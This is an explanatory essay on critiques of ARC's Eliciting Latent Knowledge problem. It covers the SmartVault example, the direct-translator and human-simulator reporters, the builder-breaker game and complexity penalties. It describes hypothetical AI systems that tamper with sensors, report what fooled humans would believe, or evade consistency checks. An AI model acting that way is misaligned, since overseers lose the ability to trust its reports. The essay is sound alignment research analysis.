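# Critiques of the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) problem and of its fit to language models

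## What the ELK problem is and which of its assumptions are disputed

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of how to train a machine learning model to report what it knows when the people training it cannot check the answer. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not necessarily state in its output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem in December 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worked through a series of training methods and found a way for each to fail. When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still counted ELK among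 the hard-to-supervise tasks of alignment. Critics have disputed its assumptions on several grounds, and most of their objections depend on details of the set-up.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so an AI does it for them. It searches over sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate best. A person can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The search would rate that sequence as highly as one that left the diamond in place, because the footage would look equally good. More cameras would help, but ARC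 does not want to rely on them, since a capable enough system may find plans that defeat those too.

The predictor takes in the camera's observations so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. Suppose it correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen because a thief will have tampered with the camera. The tampering must then figure somewhere in its computation, and in this sense the predictor "knows" about it. To extract this information, ARC adds a reporter, a second output on the same network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" ARC pictures the network as first working out what is going on and then turning the result into video, with the reporter branching off in between, but concedes in a footnote that a real model need not divide this way.

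Humans can't reliably label the hard cases, so the obvious way to train the reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that humans can follow everything that happens, and to train on the humans' answers. The hope is that the reporter will still answer truthfully when humans can no longer understand the plans. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to build a model of the situation anyway, and translating that model into human language may be the most natural way to answer questions.

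They worry that two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator answers by converting what the predictor represents into human concepts. A human simulator answers with what a human would conclude from the visible observations, without using anything else the predictor has inferred. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" in four cases.

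| What happens | What the camera shows | What humans say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and hangs a photograph of it, askew, before the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A plan that no human can follow removes the diamond and fakes the picture perfectly | The diamond | Yes (wrongly) | No | Yes |

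Humans can label the first three cases correctly, and the two reporters give identical answers in them. The reporters therefore have the same training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. Their answers differ only in the last case, where humans can't give a trustworthy label. If that case enters the training data with the label a fooled human would choose, it raises the direct translator's loss. ARC mostly sets such labelling errors aside because it sees several promising ways to reduce them, and because the two reporters have the same loss even when the labels are perfect.

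### The builder-breaker game

ARC tests training methods on paper, in a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. A round runs like this:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a hypothetical way in which the predictor and the humans might reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the method ought to produce in that case.
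4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method might produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, for example by asking for more detail and finding a contradiction in it.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker must look for another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another method. The finished system should also run about as fast and predict about as well as one without a reporter, and take a similar amount of computation to train.

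In this game, a counterexample is a consistent story in which a method yields a wrong answer. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows this. The usual sign of knowledge is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen. ARC limits itself to narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that humans understand and that have an unambiguous answer. The breaker can therefore use a story in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but not one in which a thief replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, because the right answer would then be unclear.

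ARC applies a worst-case standard. A method must work however training shapes the model, so the breaker can defeat it by describing one possible failure, even an unlikely one. Christiano had already described this approach in *My research methodology*, where he aimed for methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in severe misalignment.

For its main test case ARC assumes that the AI and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph of variables in which an arrow from one to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a probability distribution given the values of its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplied together, these give the probability of any complete state of affairs:

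P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the rest. The predictor fixes the opening video and the actions, then infers the probabilities of everything else in its net, including the later video it has to forecast. If the forecast is right because of tampering, some of the inferred variables represent that tampering. The human, who has a different net, fixes the opening video, the later video and the actions, infers the rest, and answers from the variables relevant to the question.

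Suppose the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in space. The direct translator is a reporter that searches these points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. In general, it applies a translating function T to the predictor's inferred state z and answers from T(z). The human simulator is a reporter that takes only the two stretches of video, v₁ and v₂, and the actions, a, from the predictor, runs the human's inference, H, on them, and answers from H(v₁, a, v₂). On every case with a correct human label, T(z) and H(v₁, a, v₂) lead to the same answer. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what T should do in general, or even why such a function should exist. They choose test cases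 in which the right translation is clear.

In a second round, the builder has a skilled human operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the results herself. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a human could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observers never consider, a reporter that copies the observers will make mistakes in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human net and so checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the direct translator throughout training but fails later, when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that is missing from the human net. The builder can enlarge the human net with the help of AI assistants, but the breaker can make the same reply as long as the predictor's understanding exceeds what the assistants can practically convey. In these later rounds, "human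 simulator" means any reporter that reasons within the best picture of the world that humans could be brought to understand, which may be much better than the picture any actual person has.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* opened the game to outsiders. Entrants only had to propose a method that the known counterexamples did not defeat, even if it did not solve the problem. According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes totaling $274,000.

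### What ARC claims and what it does not

Christiano and colleagues say it is "not obvious" which of the two reporters would be found by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss. Under the rules of the game, that doubt is enough to reject a method, but it is not a forecast that ordinary training will produce a human simulator. ARC told prize entrants that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". ARC also thought the problem might be solvable, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 per cent.

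ARC also does not claim that neural networks, or people, are Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues expect any real model to reason in a messy way, with heuristics, deduction and methods nobody has thought of. They defend the simplification by arguing that it would be odd for a method to work on messy networks but fail on this tidy one. They also report trying other simple cases, where similar counterexamples applied. A critic would therefore need to name a feature of real networks that makes honest reporting easier, because the fact that they look nothing like Bayes nets is a weak objection by itself. ARC thinks messiness would, if anything, make honest reporting harder, though nobody has demonstrated this. ARC acknowledges in a footnote that messiness could delay a method's failure. As a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work for realistic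 models with up to a trillion.

The two reporters differ in how they arrive at an answer, not in motive. Many readers also mistake the human simulator for a system that knows the diamond is gone and says otherwise to please people. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* corrects this reading, which its author once shared. Nothing in H(v₁, a, v₂) refers to anybody's approval. It is the reasoning of a person who sincerely wants to know where the diamond is but has only the footage to go on, and in the fourth case of the table that person would say "yes" too. The essay adds that such a reporter fails for lack of ability, because its training taught it to reason only as well as its human-labelled examples required.

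The misreading is understandable. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the bad reporter as trying to tell the questioner what he expected to hear, and Christiano and colleagues themselves liken the human simulator to a system "playing the training game". The description is also more accurate for some versions of the problem. When the labels contain mistakes, a reporter that predicts the labels scores better than one that gets the facts right. When training checks many answers against one another for consistency, the breaker's bad reporter has to work out what would look consistent to a human. The basic problem doesn't depend on any of this, so it would remain even if a model were proven to have no inclination to deceive, and a model that lies on purpose is not necessarily a human simulator.

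### The assumptions in dispute

Critics have concentrated on four assumptions:

- ARC lets a single conceivable failure defeat a method, however improbable the failure, and critics doubt that this worst-case standard is the right test.
- ARC supposes that a human simulator may be as easy to learn as a direct translator, or easier, whereas some critics expect translation to be the simpler solution because the predictor has already done most of the work.
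- The set-up presupposes a predictor that one can separate from the reporter and that has definite beliefs to read out, although, as *Two challenges for ELK* points out, it is hard to tell a model's beliefs from its other representations.
- ARC built its example around a system that forecasts camera footage, and it is uncertain how well the problem fits language models, which learn from human text and may answer that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck because that is how such texts tend to continue.

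## Whether one imagined failure should rule out a method

Under ARC's worst-case standard, one consistent story of failure is enough to reject a training method, however unlikely the story is. Christiano and colleagues defend this rule partly because they fear how future AI systems will go wrong, and partly because they think the rule makes research faster. One could accept either reason without the other.

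### ARC's reasons for planning for the worst

ARC fears that a method which works for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level. A method that depends on people catching a system's mistakes, for example, might work well until the system can outsmart people in the areas that matter, and then fail quite suddenly. The problem may also be hard to study in advance, so the first clear warning could come when the danger is already close. If AI progress is very fast at that point, researchers may not have time to develop another method. ARC therefore wants methods that keep working however large the models become and whatever they learn.

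Christiano and colleagues think that people who expect alignment to work out are implicitly relying on one of two hopes:

- ELK will turn out to be easy even for extremely capable systems, perhaps because a model trained on questions that people can answer will go on to answer harder ones honestly.
- ELK will be a problem only for superintelligent systems, and people can get by with weaker ones, using training techniques that break a task into pieces a human can understand. The weaker systems could then help to solve alignment.

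Either hope may be right, but the authors have spoken to nobody who would be content to leave the problem unsolved if both were wrong. In their example, people go on trusting AI systems that are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, even though they can't tell whether it will make tiny drones that try to kill everyone. A worst-case solution would remove the need to rely on either hope, and ARC calls finding one its plan A.

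ARC has a separate argument for studying the worst case, which is that it speeds up research. ARC can test many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and it can work on problems that existing models are too weak to exhibit. It worries that there may be only a short period between when experiments on these problems become straightforward and when somebody urgently needs the answer. It also suspects that a method for the worst case might be easier to find than one that only works in practice, because researchers can look for one in very simplified examples without waiting for experimental results.

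Many machine learning researchers had told the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the ELK problem, that theoretical work on alignment gets too little feedback. ARC shares much of this concern and expects many of the questions in alignment theory to turn out subtly mis-posed. It believes that its game, in which a builder proposes methods and a breaker imagines how they could fail, does better in this respect because each player can press the other for details. ARC treats an idea that nobody can make precise as a failure to learn from.

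Tests on paper can show that nobody has a good reason to expect a method to work in some case, but not how often that case will arise, which a developer choosing among imperfect methods would want to know. ARC doesn't really dispute this. It expects its research to be useful even if no worst-case solution exists, because experimenters can use a list of possible failures to decide what to measure, and a list of methods to find something to try when existing ones fail. ARC's best guess at a practical approach would use many of the ideas that had lost in the game. ARC also told a reader of its announcement that, without the worst-case goal, it would turn to "much messier and more empirically grounded reasoning", with results from tests on paper as only one input. So ARC isn't advising anyone to stop using a method because it loses a round.

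### Bayes nets as a test case

The Bayes net is ARC's main test case and probably the easiest to attack as unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues answer that a predictor that reasons this way is logically consistent and physically possible, so a method must still work if training happens to produce one. They also argue, on weaker assumptions, that a realistic predictor will probably use something like Bayes net inference for some parts of the world, alongside other kinds of reasoning, and that a method would have to handle those parts too.

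All of this is hypothetical. One reader remarked that hardly anyone learns Bayes nets by gradient descent, and that it might be difficult because gradient descent makes small continuous adjustments, while an arrow in a graph is either there or not. Someone replying on ARC's side agreed that such a predictor was not particularly realistic. ARC had in mind an ordinary network that happens to do something similar internally.

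ARC also assumes that the humans reason with Bayes nets, which another reader questioned. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's authors, replied that she thinks of this as an extension of the worst case, because if the beings whose values we want to preserve did reason with Bayes nets, we would not want alignment to fail for them. She and her co-author Mark Xu also argued that people must use some cognitive algorithm, that inference on a graph is plausibly part of it, and that a messier account of human thought offers nothing obvious for a training method to exploit.

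The reader reasonably replied that if messier minds don't make the problem easier, they may make it harder. The Bayes net would then not be the worst case, and a method could pass the test but still fail on real people. Cotra answered that the game has many rounds. The builder can't dismiss the Bayes net as unrealistic, but once the builder has a method that handles it, the breaker can propose a more complicated mind. Christiano expected any method that worked for Bayes nets to work for a very broad range of human minds too. He added that the builder may use human abilities that the Bayes net leaves out, such as learning from experiments.

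The reader accepted that the rules don't require Bayes nets, but was still a little wary that the report says so much about concepts in a human's Bayes net without explaining why this is a sensible model of a person. That wariness seems fair. The rules bar the builder from calling a case unrealistic, but they don't establish that a failure in the game is bad news outside it. To conclude that it is, one has to believe that the messiness of realistic cases doesn't help. ARC's evidence for this comes from the other simple cases it tried, such as a mind that deduces everything from a set of axioms. Cotra acknowledged that these cases are all simple in the same way as the Bayes net.

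One commenter proposed to match the AI's model of the vault with the human's by comparing what each predicts for future observations. In ARC's counterexample, someone wires a box to the camera and the actuators. The box simulates what a human would expect to happen in a vault with a safe diamond and sends the camera the corresponding images. In the extreme version, another AI guards the box so well that no future observation ever reveals the tampering, so the comparison can't distinguish the box from a safe diamond. ARC conceded that tampering which never leaves any sign "seems pretty unrealistic", and that more realistic kinds should be much easier to catch. It kept the example because it is so clean, and said it believed more realistic counterexamples exist, but a critic could reasonably ask to see those before rejecting the method.

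### Objections from both directions

Akash Wasil, who entered ARC's contest soon after he began learning about AI safety, reviewed the work in a 2023 comment on ARC's announcement. He benefited most from seeing the builder and the breaker at work, and found this way of thinking straightforward and elegant. But he also asked for methods to be ranked by how much they reduce risk. ARC's game doesn't rank methods, so one that fails in 1 per cent of plausible futures and one that fails in 90 per cent both lose, although the difference would matter a great deal to a developer who had to use one of them tomorrow.

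A ruder complaint came in a short forum post that compared the exercise to yak shaving, slang for an endless series of small chores before the real job. Its writer thought that a hundred pages of games and causal diagrams let people feel they were making progress, while a sufficiently smart AI could do whatever it wanted regardless. A reader replied that the diagrams are only meant to make things concrete, and that many of the pages cover simple methods and why they fail. Also, if a smart enough AI can defeat every precaution, as the writer assumes, a more lenient test for precautions won't help.

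The post did raise a fair question about why anyone should trust the reporter's answers more than they trust the AI in general. They should do so only if how the reporter was trained gives them a reason to, and ARC's game is a search for such a reason.

A more technical objection appeared in a comment on *Article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al*, a blogger's account of an early method for finding what a language model takes to be true. The blogger had argued that one can't simply train a model to report its beliefs, because the trainer would have to know which reports were accurate in order to reward them, which is the problem ELK was supposed to solve. The commenter strongly disagreed that such a reward signal is either necessary or sufficient, and thought it quite plausible that occasional rewards for truthful answers would produce a model that accurately reports its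 beliefs.

The commenter's reason was the way reinforcement learning works in practice. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a model with rewards, the size and direction of each update depend on the "advantage" of the action a that the model took in situation s:

A(s, a) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here R(s) is the reward, s′ is the situation that follows, V is a learned estimate of future reward, and γ discounts future reward. When rewards are rare, R(s) is zero at most steps, so most of the updates come from V. Rewards therefore shape the model only indirectly, and training may not produce the behaviour the reward function would score highest. The commenter asked why a model given mostly correct rewards for honesty couldn't learn to connect its picture of the world to its answers. The usual reply would be that ELK needs a solution for the worst case, but the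 commenter thought that even then it was unclear whether honesty requires perfect feedback.

This weakens the blogger's argument more than ARC's. ARC agrees that perfect labels on the cases humans understand are not sufficient, because both reporters fit them equally well. It also doesn't claim that perfect feedback on the hard cases is necessary, since it spent much of its effort on regularizers, penalties added in training that might favour the direct translator without labels on those cases. The commenter and ARC disagree about who has to make the argument. The commenter wants to know why an honest model could not result, while ARC wants a reason to expect one. The PPO equation doesn't provide that reason, because V learns from the same rewards, and a model that predicts the human's verdict would earn them just as well.

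Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another alignment group, thought ARC was not pessimistic enough. He argued that an AI's biggest gains in ability might not come from gradient descent, much as humanity's technological knowledge accumulated in culture rather than genes. The AI's concepts might then quickly become unreadable to the reporter, so the reporter would fail just as the AI became dangerous.

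Christiano replied that ARC would love examples of ways of thinking that make ELK difficult, but that this story was too vague to use because it left unclear what the AI was computing. He listed four ways a model might gain abilities outside ordinary training, including searching internally for good plans and inventing new algorithms. He thought some of these posed real problems, but none looked fatal to ARC's approach. He also thought the problems created by gradient descent itself were the most likely to occur in practice.

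ARC's standard is a little narrower than the phrase "worst case" suggests, since it covers only failures that somebody can describe concretely. A vague feeling that a method will work, or that it won't, is not enough. Another commenter objected that this will systematically produce methods that ignore unknown dangers. Christiano compared it to cryptography, where people make progress by defending against known attacks, and a sceptic who only insists that security is hard gives them nothing to fix. That seems right as advice about research, but it also means that a method could meet ARC's standard and still be unsafe. Christiano and colleagues say only that such a method would be ready for testing in practice.

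### When two methods fail together

Invented numbers help to compare Wasil's ranking with ARC's game. Suppose that method A fails in 10 per cent of the worlds we might plausibly be in, and method B fails in 40 per cent. A developer trains one reporter with each method and treats the diamond as missing if either reports that it is. The thief then succeeds only in worlds where both methods fail.

Suppose method A fails in 10 per cent of worlds and method B in 40 per cent. If the failures are independent, both methods fail in 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4 per cent, of worlds, so adding B to A more than halves the risk. If B instead fails in every world where A fails, both fail in 10 per cent of worlds, and adding B does not reduce the risk. A ranking by individual failure rates would be the same in both cases.

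ARC itself favours using several reporters in this way. Training a reporter takes little compute compared with training the predictor, so a developer could train a very large collection and investigate whenever any of them reports tampering. ARC requires that training not reward reporters for saying something scary, or for being different for its own sake. It was willing to include some riskier kinds of training data because the approaches appeared to fail for different reasons. The protection the collection gives depends on whether they actually do.

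The effect grows with the number of methods. Suppose that each of n methods fails in 40 per cent of worlds, and compare two possibilities. Either all the failures are independent, or one counterexample that defeats every method holds in 8 per cent of worlds and the remaining failures are independent. In the latter case the chance that every method fails is

0.08 + 0.92 × qⁿ

where q, the failure rate of a single method in the other 92 per cent of worlds, is 0.32 / 0.92, or about 0.35.

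| Number of methods | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, with one shared counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | 1% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 8% |

With ten methods, the shared counterexample accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Adding more methods of the same kind cannot reduce the risk below 8 per cent, so even someone who thinks entirely in probabilities has a good reason to look for cases that defeat many methods at once. One possible case is a predictor so large that translating its state takes more work than simulating a human, which is a problem for any method that favours simple reporters. ARC's game is a good way to find such cases because the breaker tries to defeat a whole category of methods before the builder fills in the details.

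There is some evidence that proposals for ELK overlap. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and they converged more than ARC had expected. ARC could sort about 90 per cent of them into families according to the counterexamples that defeat them. Different families have different weaknesses, so a combination of methods from several families might still do better than any one method. The entrants were also all responding to the same report, which would make their ideas more alike than those of people starting from scratch. Still, multiplying the proposals' failure rates as if they were independent would probably give far too low an estimate of the chance that they all fail.

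ARC's game doesn't estimate how likely a counterexample is, so it treats the shared counterexample the same way whether it holds in 8 per cent of worlds, as in the calculation, or in 0.01 per cent. In the second case, a developer with five methods should mostly worry about something else. Wasil's ranking would need those estimates. It would also need to cover combinations of methods, since scores for single methods don't show how much their failures overlap.

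### ARC's forecasts and what followed

In December 2021, Christiano and his colleagues at ARC were optimistic about the year ahead. They expected that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or understand much better what makes the problem difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture of the problem at 25 per cent.

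They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of that difficulty, and they were no longer sure that any fundamental obstacle remained. They expected rapid incremental progress, and thought that if they did get stuck, the problem would look very different by then.

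ARC changed course instead, and Christiano told Soares that it was trying to write down algorithms that would solve ELK with "heuristic arguments", a kind of reasoning about a network's behaviour that is less strict than proof. Another reviewer of ARC's announcement, looking back after the contest, still considered ELK an open problem but thought the attention it got had at least given people a better idea of how quickly such research progresses.

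According to a later summary of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) overview of its own work, ARC has moved away from the approaches surveyed in the original report. Its newer work, which includes anomaly detection, aims to explain how a network produces its outputs. ARC has described this focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a network) with formal verification (proving that a program behaves as intended).

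A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote on its blog that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since the researcher's internship there in 2022. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of ARC's homepage, ARC is currently trying to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random samples. The page still refers readers to the ELK report for the broader agenda and methodology. By August 2026, Christiano had returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls the plan to find mechanistic explanations and use them against misalignment "an ambitious bet" and says he is excited about its chances.

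None of these statements includes a claim to have found a worst-case solution to ELK or proved that there can't be one, so nobody can yet judge Christiano's 50 per cent estimate. His 25 per cent estimate is also hard to judge. The change of agenda might count as a qualitatively different picture, though it is probably not the kind of progress he had in mind, and an event with a 25 per cent probability usually doesn't happen. The team's shared optimism about 2022 looks worse. ARC learned enough to move on from its early approaches, but more than four years later it was still developing the tools it hopes to use on the problem.

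The critics have a fair practical point. ARC had promised that testing methods on paper would be fast, and it did eliminate methods quickly, but no method has yet survived. This is much weaker evidence that the worst-case standard is mistaken, because if ELK is as hard as ARC feared, one would expect equally slow progress under a sensible standard.

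## Whether honest translation is simpler to learn than simulating a human

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every correctly labelled case, so correct labels can't determine which of them training will find. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A sceptic can argue that this bias favours honest translation, and Christiano and colleagues also state this argument. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think and run inference in it to reach an answer. A direct translator can use what the predictor has already inferred about the vault, so it only has to locate each human concept in those inferences.

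This combines two claims, that the translator takes less information to specify and that it takes less computation to run. One can be true without the other, since a short program may run for years while a long table of answers gives each one instantly. A developer could exploit either advantage with a regularizer. Training would then minimise

L + λR

where L is the reporter's error on the questions, R is its size or running time, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If both reporters have the same L, the one with the smaller R wins.

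### Description length

The description length of a reporter is the number of bits it takes to specify it, given the predictor. The simulator's description must cover all the human's concepts and the relations between them, a procedure for inference, and a way of extracting the video from the predictor. The translator needs only a function for each concept. Christiano and colleagues suggest increasing the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one precise question. A translator that answers only questions about where diamonds are needs very few concepts, but they argue that the simulator still needs the entire human model to answer well.

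ARC's counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, and ARC sees no obvious upper limit. For example, the question might be how many people are in a room, and the predictor might model the room using low-level physics. If it represents rigid bodies, people may be fairly easy to find. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translator may need increasingly complicated functions to get from the predictor's variables to "three people". At some point the simulator, which needs only the video, becomes simpler than the translator.

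Christiano and colleagues concede that this example "isn't particularly realistic", and that nobody could extend it indefinitely because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks. This is enough for a counterexample under the worst-case standard, but it is much less useful for predicting what a real training run will produce, because ARC does not estimate how large a predictor would have to be before simulation became simpler than translation.

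ARC also has a more exact version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and on how many of its neighbours are alive. The predictor represents individual cells, but the people in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks. They think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally or one that flickers between sizes. To say whether an object is in a certain place, the translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells and look for it in the predictor's state. The simulator takes the totals and applies the human rules about how objects behave. As the objects get larger, the translator's stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while ARC expects the human rules to grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the translator would therefore be both longer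 and slower than the simulator.

A sceptic could reply that a large pattern made of repeated parts has a short description, so the translator's complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells only if the patterns are irregular. The sceptic could also point out that the predictor in the example never groups cells into objects, whereas a real network with limited computing power might well benefit from doing so. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, bases a sizeable part of his remaining optimism about ELK on a similar possibility, that some human concepts are useful to very different minds and therefore easy to find inside them. But he also expects a model's concepts to diverge further from human ones as it becomes more capable, which would support ARC's position.

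Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the simulator is 1,000,000 bits long, and the translator needs the same number of bits for each human concept the questions use and nothing else. If the questions use 1,000 concepts, the translator is shorter than the simulator when each concept needs fewer than 1,000 bits. If they use only 10 concepts, it is shorter when each needs fewer than 100,000 bits. The table gives the translator's total length in bits and the shorter reporter in each case.

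| Bits per concept | 1,000 concepts | 10 concepts | 1 concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500,000 (translator) | 5,000 (translator) | 500 (translator) |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 (simulator) | 100,000 (translator) | 10,000 (translator) |
| 200,000 | 200,000,000 (simulator) | 2,000,000 (simulator) | 200,000 (translator) |
| 5,000,000 | 5,000,000,000 (simulator) | 50,000,000 (simulator) | 5,000,000 (simulator) |

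Narrower questions make honest translation much simpler to learn, but only by a fixed factor. If each concept keeps getting harder to translate as the predictor grows, simulating a human will eventually be simpler even for a reporter that answers a single question.

The example probably oversimplifies both reporters. Concepts can share machinery, since a function that finds objects in the predictor's state would help with diamonds, thieves and pedestals, and this would make the translator simpler on broad sets of questions. But the simulator may not need a whole human model when the questions are narrow. A reporter that answers "yes" whenever the footage shows a diamond and no obvious photograph might match human answers on nearly all of an easy training set. If such shortcuts take 10,000 bits, a translator with 10 concepts must use fewer than 1,000 bits per concept to be simpler, so narrowing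 the questions from 1,000 concepts to 10 does not help it. The simulator would also be simpler if it could reuse a model of people already in the predictor.

To replace the invented numbers, somebody would have to measure several things in a real network:

- the size of the smallest reporter that answers correctly from the network's internal state, including in cases that would fool people
- the size of the smallest reporter that reproduces people's answers, mistakes included, from the predicted observations
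- how much machinery different concepts share
- how all of these change as the predictor grows

A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, can help with the first of these. If a small probe gives the right answers even where people would be wrong, its size puts an upper limit on the complexity of translation. A failed probe shows much less, because a slightly different one might have worked. Researchers also need test cases in which they know the truth and the people providing the labels do not. The trend across predictor sizes would matter more than any single measurement, since ARC's counterexample is about what happens as predictors grow.

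### Computation time

The sceptic's argument also seems strong on speed. The simulator has to do inference in the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look the answer up. Christiano and colleagues first object that looking things up takes a lot of computation in a very large predictor. In a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, a translator that has to read one node in every 100,000 must read 100 million. At one operation per node, that is slower than a simulator that needs 10 million operations, but faster than one that needs 10 billion.

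The simulator's running time, unlike its description length, can grow. The simulator does the best inference it can, and some inferences are very hard. The predictor has already had to make such inferences in its own terms, and the translator can reuse the results. This benefit might grow as the predictor improves, which would give the translator a lasting advantage.

ARC's counterexample is that the training questions may not require any inference that is hard for the simulator. Problems that are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, wouldn't help the translator, because the predictor couldn't solve them either. The training data would need problems that the predictor has solved but that are slow to solve within the human model, and the trainers would have to know the answers. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the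 simulator. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to build such a dataset, but they can't rule one out. They say this counterexample leaves much more hope than their earlier ones, so running time is probably the sceptic's strongest argument.

A more elaborate penalty would count all the computation behind whatever a reporter reads from the predictor, as well as the reporter's own. The predictor computes the theft before it produces the forecast video at the end of its computation. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later tears. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear, because a human's answer depends on that.

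Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to this penalty in which a careful robber first tampers with the camera so that nobody will ever notice, and will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. After the tampering, it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, even though whether he will take it is still unsettled. A bad reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe so. In some cases, this reporter still has to work out where the diamond really is. ARC thought it plausible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that better penalties would force a typical bad reporter to use direct translation internally, and that one might then extract the translator from it.

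Checking answers against one another could make simulation slower still. Suppose a harmless-looking action corrupts the camera's memory. The predictor then gives a 49 per cent chance that tampering will fool the camera and a 1 per cent chance that the vault will stop the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the action and put each chance at 1 per cent, so when the diamond looks safe, a human simulator gives the two explanations equal probability. Over many cases, it reports tampering about 25 per cent of the time and a successful defence about 25 per cent of the time, but hardly ever both. If these reports were independent, both would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator's reports don't have this correlation, so a trainer could penalise the correlation.

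To escape the penalty, the simulator must find where human expectations are wrong and adjust its answers to hide the pattern. That could take a lot of computation if it had to run the whole predictor many times. ARC replies that a model only twice the size of the human one might find the errors with little computation, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call their general case against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and leave open that some check might make honest translation much faster than simulating a human.

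Christiano has also suggested a limit on how much computation translation needs. He told a reader that the reporter's computational complexity can be arbitrarily large but might still be small relative to the predictor's, for example always 0.1 per cent of it. If "knowledge" means whatever the predictor uses to reduce its loss, he hoped that the translator would need no more computation than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human model.

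If he is right, an honest translator could be practical to run even for an enormous predictor, but it might still be slower than the simulator. If the simulator takes a billion operations and the translator takes 0.1 per cent as many as the predictor, the simulator is faster once the predictor needs more than a trillion. The limit is also harder to believe for description length. In the Game of Life, a few short rules describe how every cell behaves, but the translator has to store the pattern of every object people might ask about. ARC's report explicitly allows for a translator much more complex than the predictor.

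### Mistakes in the labels

These comparisons assume that the human labels are correct. If some are wrong, the simulator can fit them better by reproducing the mistakes, so training may favour it even if the translator is simpler.

Suppose the translator takes 800,000 bits to describe and the simulator takes 1,000,000, and that each label a reporter fails to predict adds 20 bits to its total. If the simulator predicts all the human mistakes and the translator predicts none, 10,000 mistakes cancel the translator's advantage of 200,000 bits. In a dataset of a billion labels, that is one mistake per 100,000 labels. Only predictable mistakes count. The simulator can't predict when a tired labeller will press the wrong key at random any better than the translator can, but it can learn that people are always fooled by a certain kind of fake.

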